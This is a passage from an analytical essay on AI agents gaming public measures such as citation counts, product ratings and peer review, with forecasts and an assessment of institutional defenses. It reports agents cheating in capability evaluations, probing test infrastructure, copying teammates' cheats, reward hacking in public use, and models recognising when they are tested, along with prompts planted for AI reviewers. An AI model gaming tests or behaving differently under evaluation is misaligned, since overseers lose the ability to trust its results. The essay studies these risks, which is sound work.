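The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so one badly built benchmark can't explain it.

Developers and users can reduce the problem by telling agents not to cheat. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated, four cheated more often under a stricter prompt, and the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

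Sometimes a plain description of the rules has the opposite effect. In Vaid's first team experiment, 33% of agents cheated before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read that sentence, but in only 4 of 68 when they saw just an empty record. A published formula for a citation metric gives similar information about what counts. But agents may not react to it the same way, because Vaid's agents faced a faulty test that made honest success impossible, and a citation metric has no such test.

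Reports from everyday use suggest that the behavior also occurs outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, of which a language model classified 217 as reward hacking and 87 as "metric spoofing". Nobody has verified the complaints, and people seldom post about an agent that behaved well, so these counts can't show how often agents misbehave. The complaints also don't establish that any agent has set out, unasked, to buy citations or fake reviews.

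### Copies that choose alike

Copies of a model have the same training, so they tend to have the same preferences. In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference shifted from products in the bottom row of the page to those in the top row. An update like this could change the sales of thousands of products on the same day without any change in their quality.

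Shared preferences weaken any measure that averages many opinions because, as with composite rankings, errors in the same direction don't cancel out. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 1,000 ratings is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. A product's average rating from 1,000 copies of one agent would therefore look far more reliable than it is. The 0.5 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the correlation for agents that rate real products.

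Agents can also influence each other. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes research in which agents changed their choices when they were unsure and their peers seemed confident. Vaid put 256 agents in a network where each saw six neighbors' work, and planted one cheater. After the first round, 11% of the others cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

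But copies of a model can also all behave honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on the second problem. Still, relying on a model's good record in one setting would be unwise. Vaid mentions another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

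All of this comes from programming problems and a mock store. For public measures, the premise is plausible but untested.

### Agents that read the ratings

Many shoppers already ask AI systems for advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites surveys in which 30 to 45% of US consumers used generative AI to research and compare products, and about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. Most of these people presumably still chose what to buy themselves.

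In ACES, Allouah and colleagues randomly varied each product's price, rating, number of reviews, position and labels, so differences in sales show which of these affected the models' choices. The table gives the chance that each model picks a product after a change, if it would otherwise pick that product 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
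| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Store adds an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Store adds a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

A seller can easily buy an extra tenth of a star. A product with 200 ratings that average 4.2 needs 29 fake five-star ratings to reach 4.3. For the $25 product in the earlier example, where 2.4 extra sales cover the cost of a fake review, the seller would need about 70 extra sales to cover all 29. At the rates in the table, that would take roughly 700 to 1,300 AI shoppers. The models were also less likely to choose products labeled as advertising, which gives sellers another reason to spend money on ratings instead.

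The three models date from 2025, and the agents saw one page of search results without reviews. A newer agent with more time could read the reviews and perhaps recognize fake ones. The agents were also inconsistent. When eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 picked one of the lower-rated listings 28.7% of the time. User instructions also matter, because the "Overall Pick" label had much less effect when the prompt told the agent to prioritize price.

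If agents do rely on ratings this heavily, sellers will have more reason to game them. The agents may also write the ratings. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market where AI buyers see sellers' ratings, choose what to buy and then give each purchase a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for later buyers to see. In such a market, an undeserved low rating early on could persist, because the seller would get few buyers who could correct it.

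Researchers have started to write for machine readers too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes prompts aimed at AI reviewers that ended up in published papers. A language model might follow such an instruction, which a human reader would ignore.

### Which papers language models cite

Peter Degen, a postdoctoral researcher, found that an epidemiology paper his supervisor had published in 2017 was suddenly getting an unusual number of citations. The Verge (2026) reports that the papers citing it appeared to be AI-generated. The supervisor hadn't asked for the citations, and the people behind the new papers had no obvious reason to raise his citation count. They probably just wanted publications, which need references.

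Even if nobody meant to manipulate anything, the citation count became less informative. A hiring committee that saw the sudden rise would reasonably conclude that researchers had discovered the paper's value. The case differs from the fake network on SSRN, where the reference lists looked designed to benefit particular works. It involves only one cited paper, and the judgment that machines wrote the citing papers is based on how they look. People were probably involved in all of the citing papers, so the case is better evidence of what language models can do to a citation count than of what autonomous agents can do.

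The effect on the whole literature depends on which papers language models tend to cite. If they mostly pick papers that are already famous, citation counts will increasingly measure past fame. Suppose two equally good papers have 1,000 citations and 100. If the next 1,100 citations follow the existing proportions, the papers will have 2,000 and 200, still a ratio of 10 to 1. If a language model always picks the better-known paper, they will have 2,100 and 100, a ratio of 21 to 1.

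One researcher, whose comment Retraction Watch linked to in 2026, predicts that AI tools will "smuggle" this bias, known as the Matthew effect, into new academic hierarchies in ways that are increasingly hard to audit. This fits with the *Lancet* audit, in which invented references usually carried the names of prominent researchers, but the references a model invents may not show how it chooses among real papers. The surge in citations to the 2017 paper suggests that a language model can also cite a work because it fits a formula, whether or not the work is famous.

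Human authors have always favored well-known papers. An agent that searched the literature thoroughly could do better by finding good work that people had missed, but one that relies on memory, or takes the first results from a search engine that ranks by citations, will probably make this bias worse.

### Equal access and unequal computing power

If everyone can use the same few agents, skill at gaming should matter less, because a shy researcher would get the same help as a natural self-promoter. In the correlation model, this narrower spread of gaming ability would help protect the ranking.

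But two people with the same agent can pay for very different amounts of computing. How much the extra computing helps depends on how the measure combines repeated attempts into a score. A seller who launches many near-identical products keeps only the one with the luckiest ratings, while someone who posts fake papers that all cite the same work keeps every citation. The table assumes that luck varies a product's early rating with a standard deviation of 0.2 stars, that ratings stay below the five-star maximum, and that the index counts every fake paper.

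| Attempts | Stars gained by keeping the best product | Citations gained from fake papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1,000 |

When extra attempts only give more chances to be lucky, someone who can afford 1,000 attempts instead of 10 gains about twice as much, so equal access to agents comes close to leveling the contest. But for citations, GitHub stars and music plays, the attempts add up. The same person then gains a hundred times as much, and equal access rewards whoever can pay for the most attempts. The advantage of a large budget is still limited, because 1,000 fake papers citing one work are more likely to attract attention than ten.

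More computing power can also help an agent respond faster. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents negotiate with agents that represent invented restaurants and contractors. All the models tested strongly favored the first offer they received, which gave response speed an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as that of quality. That finding concerns offers rather than ratings, but if purchases feed into a popularity count or a bestseller list, the count will partly measure how fast each seller's agent replied.

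Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle the question, in which rivals with unequal budgets all try to raise the same measure. In ACES, only one seller at a time rewrote its description. Allouah and colleagues say the gains could grow or shrink if many sellers did this at once.

The choice of agent may matter as much as the budget. Suppose two honest researchers each ask a different agent to make their work better known, and neither mentions citations. If the agents cheated as often as they did in Gray Swan's scenarios, the first researcher's agent would cheat less than 1% of the time and the second's more than 60%. The second researcher would gain an advantage they didn't want, and might never find out.

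## Ways public measures could fail under many agents

When agents cheat without telling their owners, there will be few confessions, so outsiders will have to judge the damage from the measures themselves. The table gives forecasts for six outcomes. Several can occur together, because an open count and a selective index may fail in different ways.

| Outcome | What would count as having happened by the end of 2029 | Probability |
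|---|---|---|
| Scores inflate but ranks hold | Citations per paper in the Web of Science or Scopus rise at least 20% above their pre-2023 trend, but their correlation with expert judgments falls by less than 0.05 | 35% |
| Ranks lose information | In at least one large field, the correlation of Google Scholar counts with expert judgments falls by at least 0.1 from its 2022 level | 65% |
| Stewards cannot review all flagged cases | A citation index or large publisher says that people no longer examine every case its tests flag | 80% |
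| Planted evidence incriminates the innocent | A steward or employer reverses a penalty after learning that someone else planted the citations or reviews | 35% |
| Agents amplify the same few items | In a large field, the share of new citations going to the most-cited 1% of papers rises at least 2 percentage points above its earlier trend | 45% |
| Users retreat to closed measures and known names | A study of hiring, funding or publishing finds that newcomers do worse because evaluators rely more on reputation | 60% |

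These probabilities are judgments, not results from a model. Where a test depends on a study, the probability is conditional on someone doing the study. "Expert judgments" are prizes, peer panels and similar assessments that don't rely on citation counts. Most of the evidence is about people using language models, so applying it to agents that work alone is an inference.

### What the sanction record can support

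The number of journals that Clarivate suppresses each year is a weak basis for a forecast. Even if manipulation and detection stayed the same, a yearly count of about 20 would often change by four or five through chance alone.

Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, tried to reproduce Clarivate's decisions for 2015 to 2023 using OpenCitations, a free database. The best-known open method found none of the 15 journal pairs that Clarivate had named for stacking and that could be matched to the database. The method excludes a large donor journal if the suspicious citations are a small share of those it gives, even if they are most of the citations a small recipient gets. A modified test based only on recipients flagged 10 of 28 journals on Clarivate's stacking lists, but it also flagged 3.4% of all journals, or about 1,000, so only about one in a hundred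 flagged journals was on those lists. Some of the rest have innocent explanations, such as a society that publishes two related journals, and others may be cases of stacking that Clarivate missed.

Sanctions can also come years after the behavior. The modified test flagged *Granular Computing* in every year from 2016 to 2020, but Clarivate first listed it for 2023. Mohasel Arjomandi then checked whether existing flags predicted which journals would appear on Clarivate's newest lists. One of the six newly listed journals had already been flagged, compared with 2.3% of other journals, but that difference could easily be chance.

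Clarivate's counts can therefore show that serious manipulation keeps occurring, but not how fast it is growing. To measure its growth, Clarivate would have to apply the same test to every year's data and have people check a random sample of the journals that passed.

### Scores inflate but ranks hold

In the mildest outcome, nearly everyone's score rises in about the same proportion, so the order still separates better work from worse.

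More papers mean more references, and therefore more citations for existing work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. Authors whose abstracts began to show signs of AI writing went on to post 36% more papers on arXiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who didn't use it. Part of the difference may be that people who were about to write more adopted the tools sooner. If everyone's output rose by 40% and references were spread as before, each existing paper would collect 40% more citations. A physicist's eighteenth most-cited paper might then have 18 citations instead of 13, giving the physicist an h-index of 18, which Hirsch associated with a full professorship.

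The gains were also larger for people who had been at a disadvantage. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained 43% to 89%, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Fluency in English has little to do with the quality of research, so reducing the disadvantage of less fluent authors should improve the ranking.

The nearest precedent is a version of the h-index that divides each paper's citations equally among its authors. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, compared this and similar measures with scientific awards for the 1,000 most-cited researchers in each of four fields. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, this version scored 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019, although author lists had grown enormously. It held up because its formula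 cancels out that growth, but nobody has a similar formula for canceling out machine-written citations.

An early sign would be hiring committees raising their citation thresholds while still favoring mostly the same candidates. Citation counts will more likely than not inflate without changing the ranks much. But the ranks will hold only if the extra citations are spread fairly evenly, and citations from paper mills are not. This forecast is wrong if citations per paper stay on trend, or if they rise and the correlation drops sharply.

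### Ranks lose information

The ordinary h-index did much worse in Koltun and Hafner's comparison. In physics, its agreement with awards stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. Ignoring ties, it put about two thirds of pairs of physicists in the same order as their awards in the earlier period, but only about half by 2019, as would be expected by chance.

This didn't require cheating. The physicists' average number of co-authors per paper rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019, because large collaborations list every member on every paper. A strong decline remained when Koltun and Hafner left out people who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper, so giant collaborations were not the whole cause. The study shows how much information a popular measure can lose in a decade, but it covers only the most-cited researchers, who are hard to tell apart by any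 measure. It doesn't show that the h-index is useless for physicists in general.

Cover letters lost value faster. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers submit a bid and a cover letter for short contracts. They used a language model to score how closely each letter addressed the job. Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $25.67 less. By 2024, the same difference was worth only $14.85.

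Employers had good reason to lose interest in the letters. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better letters, and those with better letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, letter scores varied more than before, so the letters had not all become alike, but the scores no longer predicted the rating. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to score lower.

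In Frankel and Kartik's model, equal gaming preserves the ranking because quality itself remains part of the score. A cover letter, however, was informative mainly because better workers put more effort into it. That effort averaged about a minute and a half, and when a machine took it over, the information was lost. Making people equally able to produce a signal therefore helps if the earlier differences between them were noise, but it removes information if those differences reflected quality.

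Citations lie somewhere in between. A useful paper still attracts readers, but a citation has also meant that someone thought the work worth mentioning in a paper that took months to write. As papers take less work to write, a citation means less. Polished writing has already lost its value as a sign of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers written without AI were more likely to be published when their prose was more complex, while AI-assisted papers were less likely to be.

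Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Yet employers lost almost nothing, because the workers they hired charged less. If citation counts follow this pattern, the good researchers whom committees overlook may lose more than the committees do.

One early sign is a weaker link between measures that used to agree. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study of 18,787 submissions in which acceptance became less closely related to later citations. Confidence in the forecast for Google Scholar is fairly high because the service counts almost anything and fake citations go to a minority of authors. It is limited by the possibility that a few thousand inflated profiles would hardly change the correlation across a large field, or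 that Google will start filtering. The forecast would be wrong if correlations with awards stayed stable in several fields while large numbers of machine-written papers kept appearing.

### More flags than people can check

Suppose a steward tests 1,000,000 papers, of which 1% are manipulated. The test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 9,000 manipulated papers and 9,900 others, so 48% of the 18,900 flagged papers are manipulated. If 10% of all papers were manipulated, the same test would flag 99,000, and 91% of them would be manipulated. The last two rows of the table assume that manipulators have adapted, so that the test catches only half of the manipulated papers.

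| Papers manipulated | Share caught | Flagged | Manipulated among flagged | Honest papers flagged | Manipulated papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 18,900 | 48% | 9,900 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 90% | 99,000 | 91% | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 14,900 | 34% | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 59,000 | 85% | 9,000 | 50,000 |

As manipulation spreads from 1% to 10%, a larger share of flags are correct, but the work of checking them grows fivefold. An investigator who needs two hours per case can check about 800 papers a year, so the steward would need 124 investigators instead of 24. At 10%, 91% of flagged papers are manipulated, but penalizing them all without checking would also penalize 9,000 papers that were not manipulated and that an investigator might have cleared.

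When agents adapt so that the test catches only half of the manipulated papers, it misses 50,000 of them instead of 10,000. The number of flags to review also falls from 99,000 to 59,000, so a steward who watched only flags might think manipulation had declined.

Finding out how many cases a test misses takes a lot of checking. *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (2026) uses a tool to look for references to journals that take authors' money without proper review. It calculates that people would have to check about 5,880 unflagged references, and find none to such journals, to show that the tool missed no more than about 0.05% of all unflagged references.

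In the screening of cancer papers for signs of paper mills, the number of honest papers flagged depends heavily on the tool's error rate. If the tool catches 90% of mill papers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, about 290 of the 4,085 flagged papers are honest. If it wrongly flags 5%, about 1,500 are. Flagged papers reportedly account for 57% of the citations to two of the journals, so a steward who removed those citations without checking would cut both journals' totals by more than half.

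The supply of human reviewers has hardly grown. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites industry data showing that invitations to review papers more than doubled over eight years, while the share accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. The lower acceptance rate nearly cancelled out the extra invitations, so editors did not get many more reviews. But submissions to the publisher Springer Nature grew by more than 30% in 2025, to 3.1 million.

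AI could do some of the checking. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that a large AI conference gave an AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that scientists rated GPT-5.2's criticisms above those of the best human reviewer. But the criticisms overlapped far more between AI reviewers (21.0%) than between human reviewers (3.1%), so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person.

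False alarms are another problem. *CitePrism* (2026) tested a citation checker on one manuscript with 104 references. The checker caught all 21 that people had judged irrelevant, but it also flagged 29 of the 83 good ones. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) mentions a journal run by AI agents whose referees saw only the text of each paper. The referees flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Both tests were tiny, and newer models will probably do better.

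Journals already have a backlog of questionable papers. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) found many that critics had publicly challenged but journals had not retracted. *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026) followed 278 authors from a network that sold authorships and found that more than 90% kept publishing after investigators exposed the network in 2022.

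The high probability is based mainly on this record and on the fact that the number of reviewers isn't growing. Early signs would include longer waits between a flag and a decision, and more journals limiting submissions. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) reports that one management journal began charging authors a fee in September 2026 because its limits on submissions hadn't been enough. The forecast would look wrong if flags multiplied but decisions took no longer and appeals succeeded no more often.

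### Planted citations and reviews

A steward with too few investigators may simply punish whoever benefits from fake citations. Grischa Liebel, who helped expose the network of fake papers on SSRN, warned Retraction Watch that someone could "automate this in a way that a colleague gets fake citations". An agent could write the papers, upload them under invented names and then report the colleague.

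Punishing beneficiaries then becomes unsafe, because it gives people a reason to plant evidence against rivals. Suppose a university finds 100 researchers whose citation counts jumped because of fake papers, and 98 of them paid for the papers. Dismissing all 100 would harm two innocent people. If rivals see that planting fake citations gets people dismissed and frame 20 more, 22 of the next 120 suspects (18%) will be innocent. Guilty researchers can also claim to have been framed, and each real case makes that claim more believable, so the threat of punishment deters fewer of them.

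The name on a fake paper is also weak evidence of who wrote it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) notes documented cases of AI-generated articles falsely attributed to real researchers. *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that researchers found 1,655 records attributed to invented authors on Zenodo, a repository where anyone with a free account can give a document a permanent identifier.

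A seller could use the same trick with reviews by buying obviously fake five-star reviews for a competitor, then reporting them in the hope that the platform removes the competitor's listing.

No case of deliberate framing has been confirmed. The nearest precedents are the SSRN case and the fake stars that merchants gave to uninvolved GitHub projects as camouflage. One researcher cited in the fake SSRN papers says he noticed abnormal activity in November 2025, and he has since closed his Google Scholar profile. A guilty person who had been caught might do the same as an innocent one, so his response doesn't show whether he was involved.

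The 35% reflects that framing is cheap and deniable but would also be hard to prove, so it could become fairly common without a single public reversal. Investigators should watch for bursts of fake citations to people who are up for promotion or in a dispute, especially if an anonymous complaint soon follows. If they traced the payments behind a large sample of these bursts and found that the person cited had nearly always paid, the worry would be misplaced.

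### The same few papers and products

Agents that both read public measures and add to them could keep widening the lead of well-cited papers and highly rated products.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed more than 63,000 sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models to fill the gaps with real papers. The models chose papers that were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as those the human authors had chosen in the same places. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) similarly found that the real papers cited by ten models had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in those fields.

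Models may favor famous papers partly because they are shown citation counts. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025) describes simulations in which hiding citation information weakened this preference in two models. A third model, the older GPT-3.5, showed no such preference.

Evidence from actual use contradicts this. Kusumegi and colleagues examined 101.6 million citations and found that authors who adopted language models later cited slightly newer work that was, if anything, about 2% less cited. Most likely, these authors used AI to search and then chose what to cite themselves, while the models in the experiments mostly chose from memory. An agent that writes alone but searches well could show either pattern. People often cite their close collaborators, and Liu and colleagues found that models do so less, which is one advantage of letting models choose.

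Suppose the most-cited 1% of papers receive 20% of the citations that people choose and 40% of those that models choose. If models chose a quarter of all references, the top papers' share would rise from 20% to 25%, well above the forecast's threshold. The rise should appear first in papers with signs of AI writing. The forecast's probability is below 50% because the largest study of real behavior found the opposite effect. If that result still holds once agents write many papers without supervision, amplification is less of a problem than laboratory results suggest.

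### A retreat to closed measures and known names

People who stop trusting a public measure still have to choose someone. They can turn to private tests, as some AI evaluators have, or to names they already know. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors who can no longer judge manuscripts by their writing to rely more on authors' reputations and institutions.

This has already happened on Freelancer.com. Galdin and Silbert found that as the value of a better letter fell, the value of a better reputation on the site rose from $27.96 to $46.24. Reputation was a poor substitute, because it and the other visible facts about a worker explained only about 3% of the differences in estimated ability. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same site around the launch of its AI writing tool. The link between a well-tailored letter and an employer's reply weakened by 52%,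 while the link between reputation and a reply grew by 22%. The letter lost value even for workers who hadn't used the site's tool, although some of them may have used ChatGPT.

This shift should hurt newcomers, who have no reputation to rely on, but the evidence that it has done so is weak. After ChatGPT, workers who had never been hired on the site went from 8% to 15% of the applicants whom employers seriously considered. Their share of all applications grew by a slightly smaller proportion, from 12.5% to 20.7%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, though they call this result preliminary.

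In Bichler and Gopal's model, genuine submissions to a journal can disappear abruptly once junk passes a certain level, because acceptance is worth less to an author when more of the accepted papers are junk. Suppose acceptance would be worth $10,000 if every accepted paper were genuine. With 1,000 genuine papers and 600 junk ones, it is worth $6,250. If half of the genuine authors decide that this is too little and leave, the value falls to about $4,500, and more of them leave. No journal is known to have collapsed this way, and a famous one could probably publish a lot of junk before its authors had anywhere better to go.

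Early signs would include employers asking for personal references instead of citation figures in job advertisements, and funders inviting applications only from people they already know. The forecast is more likely than not to be right, given how quickly employers shifted on Freelancer.com. It would be wrong if evaluators replaced the weakened measures with trial tasks or anonymous samples of work, and newcomers did as well as before.

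## Institutional defenses and their costs

Stewards and employers have good reason to defend public measures while people still trust them, because newcomers lose a way to prove themselves if evaluators fall back on names they know. Every defense also burdens honest people. The table compares five kinds of defense by what they change. Its last column is inference, based mostly on how people have evaded similar rules.

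| What the defense changes | Failure it answers | Who bears the cost | How an agent could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of an entry | More entries than people can check | Poor, new and unaffiliated authors | Spread entries over many names |
| Which entries count | Fake papers that add citations | New journals and unusual work | Place fakes where they count |
| What optimizers can learn | Memorized answers and scores just inside the rules | Outsiders who want to find errors | Probe repeatedly, or recognize a test |
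| How entries are combined | Citation rings and linked accounts | People in small fields | Use sources with no visible link |
| The reward for a high number | Most gaming | People whose best credential is a number | Game whatever replaces it |

### Caps and identity checks

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, accepts at most six grant applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. NIH (2025) announced the cap after AI tools let investigators submit more than 40 applications in a single round. NIH expected the cap to affect few people, because few submitted more than six applications a year.

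The cap took effect in September 2025. A year later, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reported more than 35,000 applications under review for one round, with some deadlines still to come. The previous record was 33,640. To keep up, most panels now discuss 30 to 35% of applications instead of about half, and applicants get shorter summaries. NIH doesn't explain the increase, and the total might have been higher without the cap. But the total can still grow under a per-person cap if more people apply, or if someone who used to send two applications sends six with an agent's help.

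NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed. The University of California, San Francisco requires its investigators to certify that their applications comply, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. Certifying takes only a moment, whether or not the certification is true.

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, limits each author to 20 papers for 2027. It also allows each author only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no qualified author. ICLR rejected a quarter of those without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members. Despite the new limits, ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before, according to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science.

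ICLR expects some people to get around the rule through "gift authorships", in which a qualified reviewer lends their name to a paper they didn't work on. The rule also hurts a newcomer with three good papers, who can submit only one. Under a cap, an author can lose a paper because a co-author is on too many other papers. Some conferences reject the excess papers by ID number. Li, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Accept More, Reject Less*, used 11 years of ICLR data to show that choosing the papers more carefully could avoid up to 19% of these rejections.

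STOC has set a stricter limit of five papers per author. It will also post every submission publicly under the authors' names and require a video in which an author explains the work. With the video, each additional paper takes some human time, at least until agents can fake it convincingly. Limits on preprints matter more for citation counts. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, reports that arXiv has decided to cap individual submissions.

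A rule meant to discourage excess submissions can inflate citation counts. To discourage authors from splitting one project into many thin papers, the machine-learning conference ICML requires an author's related submissions to cite and discuss each other. This lets reviewers see how the work was divided. But if an author publishes five related papers that each cite the other four, the rule has produced 20 self-citations.

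All these caps depend on knowing who the authors are. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) warns authors without an institution that verifying their profiles on OpenReview, a website that handles conference submissions, may take a couple of weeks. Identity records can also leak. During ICLR's review period, someone exploited OpenReview and released the names of authors and reviewers (ICLR, 2026). Reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed. A manipulator could also rent real people's identities, although this would cost more than inventing names.

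### What a $100 fee does

Institutions can charge a fee for each entry. IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) set a $100 fee per submission for its 2026 AI conference, with the proceeds going to support reviewers. It waives the fee for papers whose authors appear on no other submission.

Suppose acceptance is worth $5,000 to an author. An agent produces weak papers for $5 each, and each has a 1% chance of acceptance. The expected gain is $50 − $5 = $45 per paper, or $45,000 for someone who submits 1,000 papers. With a $100 fee per submission and no waiver, the same person would expect to lose $55,000 and would probably stop.

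A serious author with a 25% chance of acceptance can expect $1,250 from submitting a finished paper, or $1,150 after the $100 fee. A well-funded laboratory will pay the fee readily. A researcher who earns $200 a month has the same expected gain but would have to give up half a month's pay, and few lenders would lend against a one-in-four chance of publication. The fee keeps out mass submitters, but it also keeps out this researcher, even if the paper is as good as the laboratory's.

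The waiver would help her if this were her only paper and her co-authors had no others. If her supervisor were also an author on a second submission, both papers would lose the waiver. The mass submitter could put each of the 1,000 papers under a different invented name, pay nothing, and recover the $45 gain on each. The waiver is safe from this abuse only if each new verified identity would cost the submitter more than $45. A waiver based on income would suit her better, but someone would have to check incomes.

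### Choosing which entries count

A measure's steward can let anyone submit entries but count only some of them. Selective citation indexes do this, though papers suspected of coming from paper mills still got into 19 of the 20 cancer journals described earlier.

The easiest entries to exclude are those with an error that anyone can confirm. In 2026, ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed fabricated reference and let authors appeal. A simple search can also find unfinished papers. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) used an automated search, with matches checked by hand, to find 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and ten arXiv papers that described their own results as placeholders or left blanks for them. One table had a note saying its values "must be replaced by measured results before submission". Shah points out that such notes don't prove that AI wrote the papers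 or that anyone meant to deceive.

An agent can easily learn to delete a telltale note, so to exclude a careful fake, the steward has to judge whether the work is sound. This takes longer than looking for such notes and produces more mistakes. Those mistakes will tend to hurt authors whose work looks unfamiliar, such as those who work in new fields or publish in small journals.

### Hidden tests and changing rules

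Vaid's agents cheated far more often after they saw a cheat that the grader had accepted. A measure's steward can make this kind of learning harder by withholding the test, replacing it regularly or, like Clarivate, keeping the thresholds secret.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,200 questions. The steward could use a different 100 each month and publish them afterward. A model that had memorized last month's answers would gain nothing, and outsiders could still find faulty questions. At $500 per question, this would cost $600,000 a year. The scores would also be noisier than on the full set, because a model that can answer 80% of such questions will typically score about 4 points too high or too low on a set of 100. The steward could reuse some questions to compare one month with another, but those questions would have longer to leak.

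Citations are public, so a steward can't hide them, but it could vary which ones count. A journal that stacks citations for a rival or a partner aims them at papers from the two years in the impact factor formula. If the index instead drew two of the last five years at random, only about 25 of 62 citations aimed at two particular years would count on average. Editors could respond by spreading citations over all five years, but they would need more citations to get the same effect. Honest journals' impact factors would also vary more from year to year.

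A secret test can still fail if the system being tested detects it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) notes that Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them, and that advanced AI models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated. An agent that can tell could behave well during the test without knowing the questions in advance.

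### Discounting linked sources

Citation-Constellation is a free tool that sorts a researcher's citations by how closely the citing authors are connected to the researcher. Alam (2026), in *Where Do Your Citations Come From?*, describes two scores. The strict one, BARON, is the percentage of classifiable citations that come from people with no detected link to the researcher. The other, HEROCON, gives partial credit to linked sources:

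| Source of the citation | Credit in HEROCON |
|---|---|
| The researcher | 0 |
| Someone in the same department | 0.1 |
| A co-author | 0.2 |
| Someone elsewhere in the same institution | 0.4 |
| A co-author's co-author | 0.5 |
| Someone with no detected link | 1 |

Alam's own profile has 122 citations, of which 12 are self-citations, 6 come from co-authors, 101 come from outsiders and 3 can't be classified. BARON counts only the outside citations as a share of those that can be classified, which gives 101/119, or 84.9%. HEROCON also counts each co-author citation as 0.2, which adds 1.2 to the numerator and raises the score to 85.9%.

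A steward who applied these weights to citation counts would weaken some citation rings. In the ring of ten authors described earlier, each member gained 45 citations a year. The weights would reduce that to 9 if the members had written papers together, but would leave it at 45 if they had avoided coauthoring and worked at different institutions.

Bought citations are a worse problem, because the sellers' invented authors appear to have no connection to the buyer. Suppose a researcher has 100 citations, 64 of them from outsiders. Buying 100 more from unconnected names raises BARON from 64% to 82%. A steward who rewarded a high BARON would therefore increase the demand for bought citations. Discounting linked sources works only with identity checks or another way to exclude fake authors.

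It also penalizes people in small fields, where nearly everyone has worked with everyone else's collaborators. Alam acknowledges that a low score may simply reflect a small field. He calls the weights experimental and has not yet tested the scores against any independent measure of quality or integrity. He says nobody should use the scores for hiring, promotion or funding. The tool is best suited to helping investigators decide where to look.

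### Making a high number worth less

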